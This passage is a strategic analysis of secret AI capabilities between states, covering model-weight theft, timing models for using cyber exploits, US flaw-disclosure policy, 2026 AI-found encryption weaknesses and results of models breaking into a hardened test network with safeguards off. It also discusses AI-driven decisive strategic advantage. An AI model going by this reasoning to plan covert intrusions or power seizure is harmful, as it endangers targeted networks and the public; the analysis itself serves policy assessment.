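RAND has also defined five levels of security for AI models. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop the most capable state agencies, which can assign more than 1,000 people to stealing a model. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, describes how an agency's hackers could attack the network while other officers recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or study a building's power use for clues about the model inside.

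Keeping a model's weights on an isolated machine helps protect them, but only until somebody needs to use the model. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. He also thought that strict isolation was necessary only for the small groups who work directly with the weights, since most of a company's staff do not need to read them.

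Companies have not tried to stop every attacker. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company from the attackers it aimed to stop, and these are the ones State A would worry about most. Anthropic's security may have improved since, but attackers have better tools too. If Mythos can find flaws in classified American systems within hours, a rival with a similar model can presumably find flaws in an AI company's systems.

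The best-documented losses involve methods and outputs. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022, and Google did not discover it until December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Neither case involved stolen weights. But a competent thief would copy the weights without removing the original file and keep the theft secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no one has stolen any.

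A government site can leak even if it is better guarded than a company. In 2016 and 2017 an anonymous group published hacking tools it had taken from the NSA, and criminals and other states soon used them.

This evidence does not yield a probability, so an assessor has to choose one and see how much the answer depends on it. A risk of 5% a month sounds small, but it adds up to

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

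over a year. That may be too high for a small group at an isolated site, and too low for a company with thousands of employees and several determined foreign agencies after its model.

### From calendar months to usable months

Suppose that State A has a secret system and that an equivalent open-weight model will appear after nine months, close to the 8.5 months estimated earlier for hacking. Each month there is a 5% chance that somebody steals or leaks the system, and for simplicity a theft ends the lead at the end of that month. A then has the system to itself in month $m$ only if it got through the previous $m - 1$ months without a loss. The expected number of exclusive months is

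$$\sum_{m=1}^{9} 0.95^{\,m-1} = \frac{1 - 0.95^{9}}{0.05} \approx 7.4.$$

A cannot use the system immediately. It has to install it on classified networks, find enough chips, train operators and choose targets. If this takes four months, only months 5 to 9 are usable, and their expected number is

$$\sum_{m=5}^{9} 0.95^{\,m-1} \approx 3.7.$$

Outcomes vary widely around the average. A has a 66% chance of getting all five usable months, and a 19% chance of losing the system during the four months of preparation, in which case it gets none.

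If the open-weight model arrives after six months instead of nine, only months 5 and 6 remain:

$$0.95^{4} + 0.95^{5} \approx 1.6.$$

The catch-up time has fallen by a third, but the usable time has fallen by more than half, because preparation still takes four months.

| Open equivalent arrives after | Monthly risk of theft or leak | Months of preparation | Expected exclusive months | Expected usable months |
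|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5% | 4 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| 6 months | 5% | 4 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 9 months | 2.5% | 4 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| 9 months | 5% | 2 | 7.4 | 5.4 |

With these numbers, A gains much more from halving its preparation time than from halving the risk of theft. The two goals can also conflict, because preparing faster may mean giving more people access earlier, and any of them could leak the secret.

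The usual mistake is to assume that every month of a lead is usable. An official who hears that A is nine months ahead may plan nine months of operations, when A should expect fewer than four usable months. B can make the same mistake about A's lead and become more alarmed than necessary. GCHQ's four-year lead on RSA is the extreme case, since apparently none of it was usable.

B also needs time to prepare, and whether that helps A depends on the task. If B takes four months to turn the open-weight model into a working attack tool, A's advantage in attacking others lasts until month 13. But B may need only days to run the same model on its own software and begin fixing the vulnerabilities it finds, so A's advantage in breaking into B's networks could start to shrink as soon as month 9.

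## Deciding when to use, keep or reveal a secret capability

State A in the last example could expect fewer than four usable months from a nine-month lead, so it has to decide quickly what to do with them. It can use the capability in secret, save it for a more important occasion, show it to a rival as a threat, or warn the people who can repair the weakness it relies on. Each choice can make some of the others less useful. B's engineers may find a flaw once A has used it against them, and if A reports a flaw to the manufacturer, nobody will be able to exploit it for long.

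### Waiting for a good roll

Intelligence services had to decide when to use secret capabilities long before AI. During the Second World War, Britain controlled German spies who sent false reports home, and a big enough lie would probably have exposed them. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) treated double agents, broken codes and new weapons as one problem, because using such a resource to surprise an opponent usually means risking its loss. His answer was that the owner should leave the resource unused until the stakes reach a certain threshold.

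He illustrated the threshold with a dice game. His payoffs fit a game in which the number on the die stands for the stakes. A player who uses the resource wins twice that number in dollars and stops, and a player who waits loses the number and rolls again. Suppose the player waits for a three or more. The winning roll is then 4.5 on average, and before it comes the player can expect half a losing roll, at an average cost of $1.50 per losing roll:

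$$2 \times 4.5 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = 8.25 \text{ dollars}.$$

This is the best threshold. Using the resource on the first roll brings $7 on average, and waiting for a six loses $3.

### Persistence, stealth and stakes

In the dice game, the resource works only once and doesn't lose its value while unused. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) changed both assumptions in *Timing of cyber conflict* to suit tools for breaking into computers. They define persistence, $P$, as the chance that an unused tool will still work in the next period, for instance a year later. Stealth, $S$, is the chance that it will still work after its owner uses it. They also include a discount factor, $w$, because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today.

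The owner again picks a threshold. Let $q$ be the chance that the stakes reach it in a given year, and $G$ the average gain when they do. The value of the tool is then

$$V = q(G + wSV) + (1-q)wPV.$$

The first part covers the years in which the owner uses the tool, collects $G$, and has a chance $S$ of still owning something worth $V$ next year. The second part covers the years of waiting. Solving for $V$ gives

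$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P-S)}.$$

Suppose that stakes of 1 to 6 are equally likely each year, with $w = 0.9$ and $S = 0.5$. An owner who waits for a 3 has $q = 4/6$ and $G = 4.5$, so with persistence of 0.9 the tool is worth

$$V = \frac{3}{1 - 0.81 + 0.24} = \frac{3}{0.43} \approx 6.98.$$

| Lowest stakes at which the owner uses the tool | $q$ | $G$ | $V$ if $P = 0.9$ | $V$ if $P = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
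| 1 | 1.00 | 3.5 | 6.36 | **6.36** |
| 2 | 0.83 | 4.0 | 6.80 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.5 | **6.98** | 5.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.76 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 5.5 | 5.91 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 1.82 |

Using the tool instead of waiting lowers the chance of having it next year from $P$ to $S$, a loss of $w(P-S)V$. The owner should use it whenever today's stakes exceed that loss. With persistence of 0.9, the loss is about 2.5 and the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3. With persistence of 0.5, the loss is zero and the owner should use the tool at once.

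Using the tool sacrifices no future value in the second case only because persistence and stealth happen to be equal. Anything that helps outsiders find flaws faster will shorten the life of used tools as well as unused ones. If stealth falls in proportion to persistence, from 0.5 to about 0.28, immediate use is still best, but it beats waiting for a 2 by only 4.67 to 4.65.

The answer also changes if a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as Axelrod and Iliev think they do in international affairs. If the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an owner whose capability has a persistence of 0.9 and a stealth of 0.5 should wait until the stakes reach 16. With a persistence of 0.5 and a stealth of 0.28, the owner should still wait until they reach 4. Lower persistence therefore lowers the threshold in both versions, but not always to the lowest stakes.

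The rediscovery rates in the previous section allow a rough estimate of persistence. RAND's 5.7% a year gives $P \approx 0.94$, and the illustrative 5.7% a month gives $0.943^{12} \approx 0.49$. Stealth is harder to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev use the 312-day average length of a zero-day attack as a benchmark, but the figure comes from a 2012 study and depends heavily on how carefully the victim watches its network.

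One of the four past cases used to test the model was Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It relied on four zero-days, so a few patches could have made it useless, but its designers hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. In the model, low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, and the attackers apparently did use Stuxnet early.

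The Chinese government did worse in September 2010, when it cut off exports of rare earths after Japan detained a trawler captain. Electronics makers need rare earths, and China supplied 97% of the world's exports, a position it could have kept for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then paid for production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved the threat for a bigger dispute.

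The cases only weakly support the model, because Axelrod and Iliev judged persistence and stealth after they knew what had happened. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin explain the same four cases with a different model.

### Why open models favour early use

Axelrod and Iliev worried about the market in zero-days, where the American government was the biggest buyer. As more people search for flaws, each secret flaw is less likely to remain usable, so its owner should use it sooner. Fast-improving open-weight models strengthen this effect because anyone can download one and use it to search for the flaw a government is saving.

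A short window also leaves little time for a great occasion to arrive. Suppose that a serious crisis has a 2% chance of starting in any month, and that A has five usable months. The chance that a crisis starts in time is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\%.$$

If A saves its capability for a crisis, it will probably never use it. A's planners may realise this and decide to use the capability while it lasts, either for ordinary spying or for something more dangerous. Axelrod made a similar point in a 1979 footnote, arguing that if a resource decays at a steady rate each year and important events are rare in peacetime, its owner has a reason to use it in peacetime, for example to influence which weapons the other side buys.

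State B should not treat a quiet year as proof that State A has no secret capability. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, because an attacker may be waiting for them to rise. If open models are about to catch up, A has less reason to wait, so a quiet year is somewhat better evidence that A has no secret capability. But it may also mean that A is already inside B's networks and B has not noticed.

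### What the timing model leaves out

The equation counts gains but has no separate term for losses. Paulson and Griffin give the example of the German chancellor Angela Merkel, whose discovery that her phone had been bugged damaged relations with the United States. In their version, a tool brings a gain $G$ in each period until the victim discovers it, and a loss $L$ in each period afterwards. With the same $w = 0.9$ and $S = 0.5$, and with constant gains and losses, immediate use is worth

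$$\frac{G}{1-0.45} - \left(\frac{0.9}{1-0.9} - \frac{0.45}{1-0.45}\right)L \approx 1.82\,G - 8.18\,L.$$

Using the tool is therefore worthwhile only if the gain is more than 4.5 times the loss. The ratio is high because the losses continue forever; it would be much lower for a government that expects the anger to pass in a year. Paulson and Griffin also show that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the owner should use the tool at once or never, because waiting won't bring a better opportunity.

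The timing model also leaves out a rival who tries to anticipate when A will act. B may suspect that A will soon use its capability, and disconnect its networks or strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how each side's fear of the other's fear can multiply the chance of an attack. Axelrod and Iliev left such two-sided conflict to future research.

Axelrod also assumed that the owner's choice does not affect the stakes. That is reasonable for secretly reading someone's messages but a poor assumption for shutting down their power grid, because the attack may itself start the crisis. The model is therefore a better guide to espionage than to sabotage, and a low threshold in the table does not mean that A would be wise to attack.

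### Revealing a capability to a rival

A capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. Revealing it to a rival can deter an attack or give weight to a demand, but the rival can then adapt and take away the military advantage. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine this trade-off in their 2020 article *Conceal or Reveal?*. They argue that a state has more reason to reveal a capability if the rival would struggle to counter it and if the state has other ways to do the same job in a war.

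The late Cold War had examples of both choices. In the 1980s the US Navy talked openly about hunting Soviet missile submarines in their home waters. Quieter submarines take many years to build, so the Soviet Union could not quickly remove the threat. The United States kept quiet about Canopy Wing, a project to disrupt Soviet military communications, because a change of equipment or procedure might have defeated it. (An American soldier sold the secret to East Germany anyway.)

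By this standard, a single software flaw is a poor choice to reveal, because B can repair it in days and end the threat. An AI system that keeps finding new flaws is better to reveal, since B can't repair flaws it doesn't know about. But A has to convince B that the system exists, and B may want proof because states often exaggerate. The most convincing proof would be something like a copy of B's own secret files, but that would show B's engineers which network to inspect.

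If A reveals the system, B also learns that such a system is possible, which may shorten A's lead. A should therefore weigh the months of use it would give up against what it would get in return. A loses little by revealing the system if B can adapt in two months and an open-weight equivalent will arrive in three, but it loses a lot if the system would otherwise stay exclusive for two years.

### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

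The fourth choice is to tell the people who can fix the problem. The US government's procedure for this is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. When an agency discovers or buys a flaw that is not publicly known, it notifies a secretariat at the NSA. The secretariat informs the other members, which include the CIA, the Treasury and the departments of State, Commerce and Homeland Security. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation.

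A review board then considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations. The members vote if they can't agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer should normally hear within seven working days. If it withholds the flaw, it reviews it every year.

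A yearly review was enough when others rediscovered vulnerabilities as slowly as RAND measured in 2017, but it is far too infrequent for software that people search for flaws as heavily as they now search Linux.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm if someone steals the tool that exploits it. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for about five years and told Microsoft only after losing its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017. Two months later, North Korean hackers used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the patch.

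Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter deals with weaknesses in information systems and their components. A mathematical attack may affect millions of products at once, with no single manufacturer to inform. The process also governs only what agencies find or acquire, so a company that makes a discovery can publish it unless the government persuades or orders it not to.

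Outsiders can rarely check how an agency behaved. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption software. Soghoian recalls that Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

### The encryption discoveries of 2026

Most encryption on the internet relies on RSA or elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone has publicly shown, very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has approved replacements that use different mathematics. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the switch to these replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography.

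AI then became a second reason for haste. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most common cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Anthropic could publish both because neither affected a system in use.

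Other findings stayed private. VandeHei reported that since the summer at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reported that the administration asked for a pause in this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. He names no source for the request, and the official statements do not mention it.

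On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to encryption already in use. Soghoian points out that people then confused this public research with the private findings.

The NSA issued its public warning on Wednesday 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. It told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted at length in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). These systems also had a 1 January deadline under the agency's existing rules (Otto 2026, *NSA urges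 faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which many websites use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office. They assessed that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. That wording does not rule out a narrow threat or one some months away.

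Late that night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly supported the government's guidance and called for the new standards as soon as possible. Sabin and Olson (2026) reported in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that private briefings had come before the call. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

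On 3 December British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and posed no immediate threat. NIST said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones, but named no algorithm. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

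The official account left gaps, and people guessed at what had been discovered. Filippo Valsorda, who had checked the origin of the NSA's seeds in October, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the guidance that it might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of those curves, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word more loosely than other people. The two accounts agree, but Valsorda's is an inference and Schneier's rests on one unnamed person, so an assessor should not treat it as confirmed that the discovery affects P-256.

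On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the government and the companies had coordinated that day's statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

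The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They may have meant this as a polite reply to the reported request for a pause.

### What nobody outside knows

The public doesn't know which algorithms are weak, how much computing power an attack would need, or when the companies found the weaknesses. Without the dates, outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly. The public also doesn't know whether the NSA had already found them. Soghoian observes that the agency claims to be the largest American employer of mathematicians, and that the last US codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. He argues that if the NSA did know and kept quiet, an earlier warning could have spared the country a rushed and expensive upgrade.

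No public evidence shows that any agency has exploited the findings, but this means little because decrypting a recorded message leaves no trace on the victim's computer. In the timing model, such a capability's stealth almost equals its persistence, so its owner should use it at once. The owner risks exposure only by acting on what they read. An agency with a working attack would therefore probably be using it already.

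### Whether disclosure was the better choice

The 2026 case can be judged with two quantities, the persistence of the discovery and the country's own need for protection. Suppose that keeping a weakness secret for another year brings an agency intelligence worth $g$. With probability $1 - P$, a rival finds the weakness during that year, and the country suffers extra harm $H$ because nobody warned it. Keeping the secret is worthwhile only if

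$$g > (1-P)H.$$

At RAND's old rate of 5.7% a year, disclosure is better only if the harm is more than 17.5 times the gain. That threshold falls to twice the gain at a persistence of 0.5.

Persistence was probably low, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months and a third was making progress. But American companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so their results are not fully independent, and a Chinese developer might need longer than the second American one did. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months in hacking, which is the closest available guide, but nobody has published a figure for this kind of mathematics.

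The defensive need was very large. Americans use the affected kinds of encryption for banking, private messages and much of the government's own work, and replacing it takes years. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials in the United States and elsewhere want to finish the replacement by 2031. If the findings dated from July 2026 and a rival matched them seven months later, in February 2027, an organisation that finished at the start of 2031 would be exposed for almost four years. Delaying the warning by a month would tend to add a month to the exposure.

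So a warning was probably right, though it had drawbacks. Rivals learned from it that there was something to find, and the list of methods to remove gave them a clue about where to look, as the design of DES once did. Soghoian also fears that organisations will rush the upgrade and break important systems, as network changes did in a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration. The government and the companies tried to limit what rivals learned by publishing the remedy without the discovery. The months of private discussion beforehand are harder to judge, because they gave officials time to check the findings and prepare guidance but delayed everyone else's repairs.

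A codebreaking agency loses less by disclosing a weakness in encryption than the holder of an ordinary software flaw would lose by disclosing that flaw. A patch closes a software flaw on every machine that installs it, but new encryption can't protect messages that an agency has already recorded. If the NSA can turn the findings into a working attack, it can keep using that attack for years after telling Americans to change their encryption, both on its archives and on foreign networks that are slow to upgrade.

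## Judging what a lead can achieve

The timing model requires a figure for what State A gains each time it uses its capability, and the figures so far were invented. To estimate a real one, an assessor has to trace the steps from a model gaining a new capability to a rival government doing something A wanted.

### From a better model to a political result

That path has four steps. The model must give A access to something it could not reach before, such as B's military networks. A's agencies must then use that access in an operation, with people to choose targets and read the data collected. The operation must affect B, for instance by delaying a shipment of missiles. Finally, A must gain something politically, which usually means B makes a different decision.

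Cyberattacks often damage their targets without achieving the attacker's strategic goal. Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium, and analysts still dispute how long the attack delayed its programme. In December 2015 hackers whom Ukraine and the United States linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for up to six hours, but Ukraine made no concessions.

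Suppose that A's chance of getting into a network is 0.45, and that the later links hold with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. (All four are invented.) The chance of a political gain is then

$$0.45 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.027.$$

A better model that raises the chance of access to 0.9 doubles the result to 5.4%. Even certain access would raise it only to 6%. Any further improvement has to come from the later links, where a model that is good at hacking may not help much.

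### What the December 2026 cyber test measured

Researchers have measured access better than any other link. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's office, management and research systems are separate, and administrators have to use a dedicated workstation. Unlike earlier test networks, it has no deliberately planted weak path. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to obtain the password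 hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research system's main administrator. AISI gave them no instructions beyond this goal.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test network to hold for a lot longer.

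| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The public got GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On this network, a lead of about four months was therefore the difference between never getting in and always getting in. (Twelve successes out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.) The cost is also tiny by a government's standards. At the median price, attacking 10,000 such networks would cost

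$$10{,}000 \times \$168 = \$1.68 \text{ million}.$$

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, although a government might also get a model without them through its own arrangement with the developer. The network had only automated protection, with no security team watching it. Zorz lists three further weaknesses. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login secrets harder to steal, because it did not work well with the test's virtual machines. The systems lacked patches from September onwards. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and bypass the outer defences.

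Other conditions made the test harder than a real operation. The models had no human help, and AISI thinks a skilled person, a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve on the results. Zero Energy also lacked the careless employees and forgotten old computers that real companies have.

The missing security team matters most for a covert programme, because A would want to get in without B noticing. AISI's networks have also generally lacked penalties for setting off alarms, so a model that sets off many can score as well as one that sets off few. In a test on real organisations, the American agency CISA sent its own hackers against two operators of critical infrastructure, and they gained control of the central login systems at both. One organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, while the other organisation noticed nothing, according to The Hacker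 News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the results suggest that A should expect some of its targets to detect it and others to miss it entirely.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, and AISI says its results support the rating. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both definitions concern gaining access, and neither requires that the attacker can do anything useful with it.

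### Repairing one's own systems first

A can also use the same model to defend its own networks. Aschenbrenner, who predicts a government AGI project, writes in *IV. The Project* of Situational Awareness that the project's initial priority would be countermeasures against rivals with superhuman hacking and other new weapons.

Suppose that A has the 8.5-month lead in hacking estimated earlier, and that each month it can fix a fifth of its networks that are still vulnerable. When an equivalent open-weight model arrives,

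$$0.8^{8.5} \approx 15\%$$

of them remain vulnerable. If A spends the first four months preparing attacks instead, the figure is $0.8^{4.5} \approx 37\%$. A repair also keeps its value after the window closes, whereas an attack tool that everyone has gives A no advantage.

Whether a fifth a month is realistic depends less on finding flaws than on getting people to fix them. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that the makers of Linux had patched more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the centre did report a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but the attackers were using cheap open models and none of the weaknesses was new (Martin, 2026,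 *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Presumably the victims had had time to fix these weaknesses but had not.

Dave Chismon, the centre's technology chief for architecture, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). His argument starts from a researcher's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An administrator whose AI agent crashes a server may have shut down a hospital, whereas an intruder who crashes one loses an afternoon's work.

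A also loses some of its means of attack when it repairs flaws. If A reports a Linux flaw so that its own ministries get a patch, B gets the patch too. A can avoid this by fixing only its own copies, but then its networks may reveal what it knows, as the design of DES did.

### How a small lead could become decisive

The strongest argument that a lead could be very valuable is that AI may speed up AI research. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that once a system can improve AI, each improvement helps to produce the next, and the system may go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will finish it before its nearest rival has begun, and may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If the transition takes years, several projects will probably go through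 it at the same time.

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He wrote in *IV. The Project* that a lead of months could be decisive in a military conflict.

The feedback does not necessarily make the lead any longer. If B follows the same path as A five months later, it will still be five months behind when both are moving quickly. But more happens in those five months. If research runs at $v$ times its old speed, a lead of $L$ months is worth

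$$v \times L$$

months of progress at the old speed. Five months are worth 10 at double speed and 50 at ten times the speed, which is more than four years. The argument for a decisive advantage therefore needs four things to be true: that AI can do most of the research, that the acceleration continues, that rivals do not get the same benefit soon enough, and that better AI turns into power that they can't resist.

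The share of research that AI does is rising fast. Anthropic now publishes measurements of AI's role in its own AI research. Its model Claude led about 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff did them, and had a separate copy of Claude rate how automated they were. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and people might have given lower ratings.

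Evidence also suggests that AI is still weak at choosing what to research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote research papers on open-ended questions and expert reviewers rejected them all. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported.

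The main evidence for overall acceleration is the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this already meets Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop it. However, METR says much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations.

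A simple calculation shows why a doubling need not lead to a tenfold increase. Suppose that AI makes 90% of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The whole process then runs

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/s}$$

times as fast. A value of $s = 2.25$ gives the doubling that METR estimated, but even an infinite $s$ gives only a factor of 10. The limit will rise if AI takes over the remaining work, as the jump from 1% to 26% suggests it may. It could also be lower if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, however quickly AI designs them.

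The leader has so far shown no sign of widening its lead. OpenAI describes much the same acceleration as Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and open-weight models have stayed within a few months of closed ones. We would expect a stable lag if followers benefit from the same feedback. But internal models may be pulling ahead without outsiders knowing, which makes the stable lag less reassuring.

Turning faster research into military power takes longer because a state must still build the equipment. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, sensors could find submarines that their designers had expected to stay hidden for many more decades. A five-month lead at that pace would be worth about four years of sensor research, but the leading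 state would still need to manufacture the sensors and deploy them at sea before its rival caught up. The rival could also use AI to hide its submarines better, for example with underwater drones that imitate them. An essay from the Modern War Institute concludes that decisive leads in this contest may be short and hard to recognise at the time.

On this evidence, AI is speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, but the claim that this would lead to a decisive strategic advantage is an extrapolation. A small hidden laboratory is also a poor place for this feedback loop to start, because it has fewer chips and researchers than the leading companies. A state would be more likely to gain such an advantage by taking exclusive control of a leading company's internal models, so an assessor worried about this outcome should look for signs of such control.

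### Slow adoption and few users

Even a very capable system achieves little until the organisation using it changes its way of working. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it needs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Britain had the first flat-deck aircraft carrier in 1918, but by the Second World War the United States and Japan had overtaken it in using carriers.

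Many of the national security officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed named adoption of AI as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Two of them argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger lives.

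A lead measured in months would be of little use if adoption took decades, but the delay varies a lot between uses. The NSA had Mythos within weeks of its announcement, and a few dozen hackers can change their tools without retraining an army. In May, though, the agencies still lacked the chips to run the newest ChatGPT for their analysts. Slow adoption is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a secret model will soon transform a navy, but a weak reason to doubt that it will help a codebreaking agency.

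Secrecy makes adoption slower still, because every new user is another person who might talk or lose something. In the Second World War the Allies had a radio fuse that made shells explode close to their target. American ships used it from January 1943, but commanders kept it from troops fighting on land in Europe until December 1944, for fear that the Germans would recover an unexploded shell and copy it. A government that limits its best model to 200 cleared analysts likewise keeps it from other people who could use it, however good the model is.

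### Gains that need no threat

A secret capability is useless for coercing B until A reveals it, but it can still help A take something without B's consent, such as a document or a better negotiating position.

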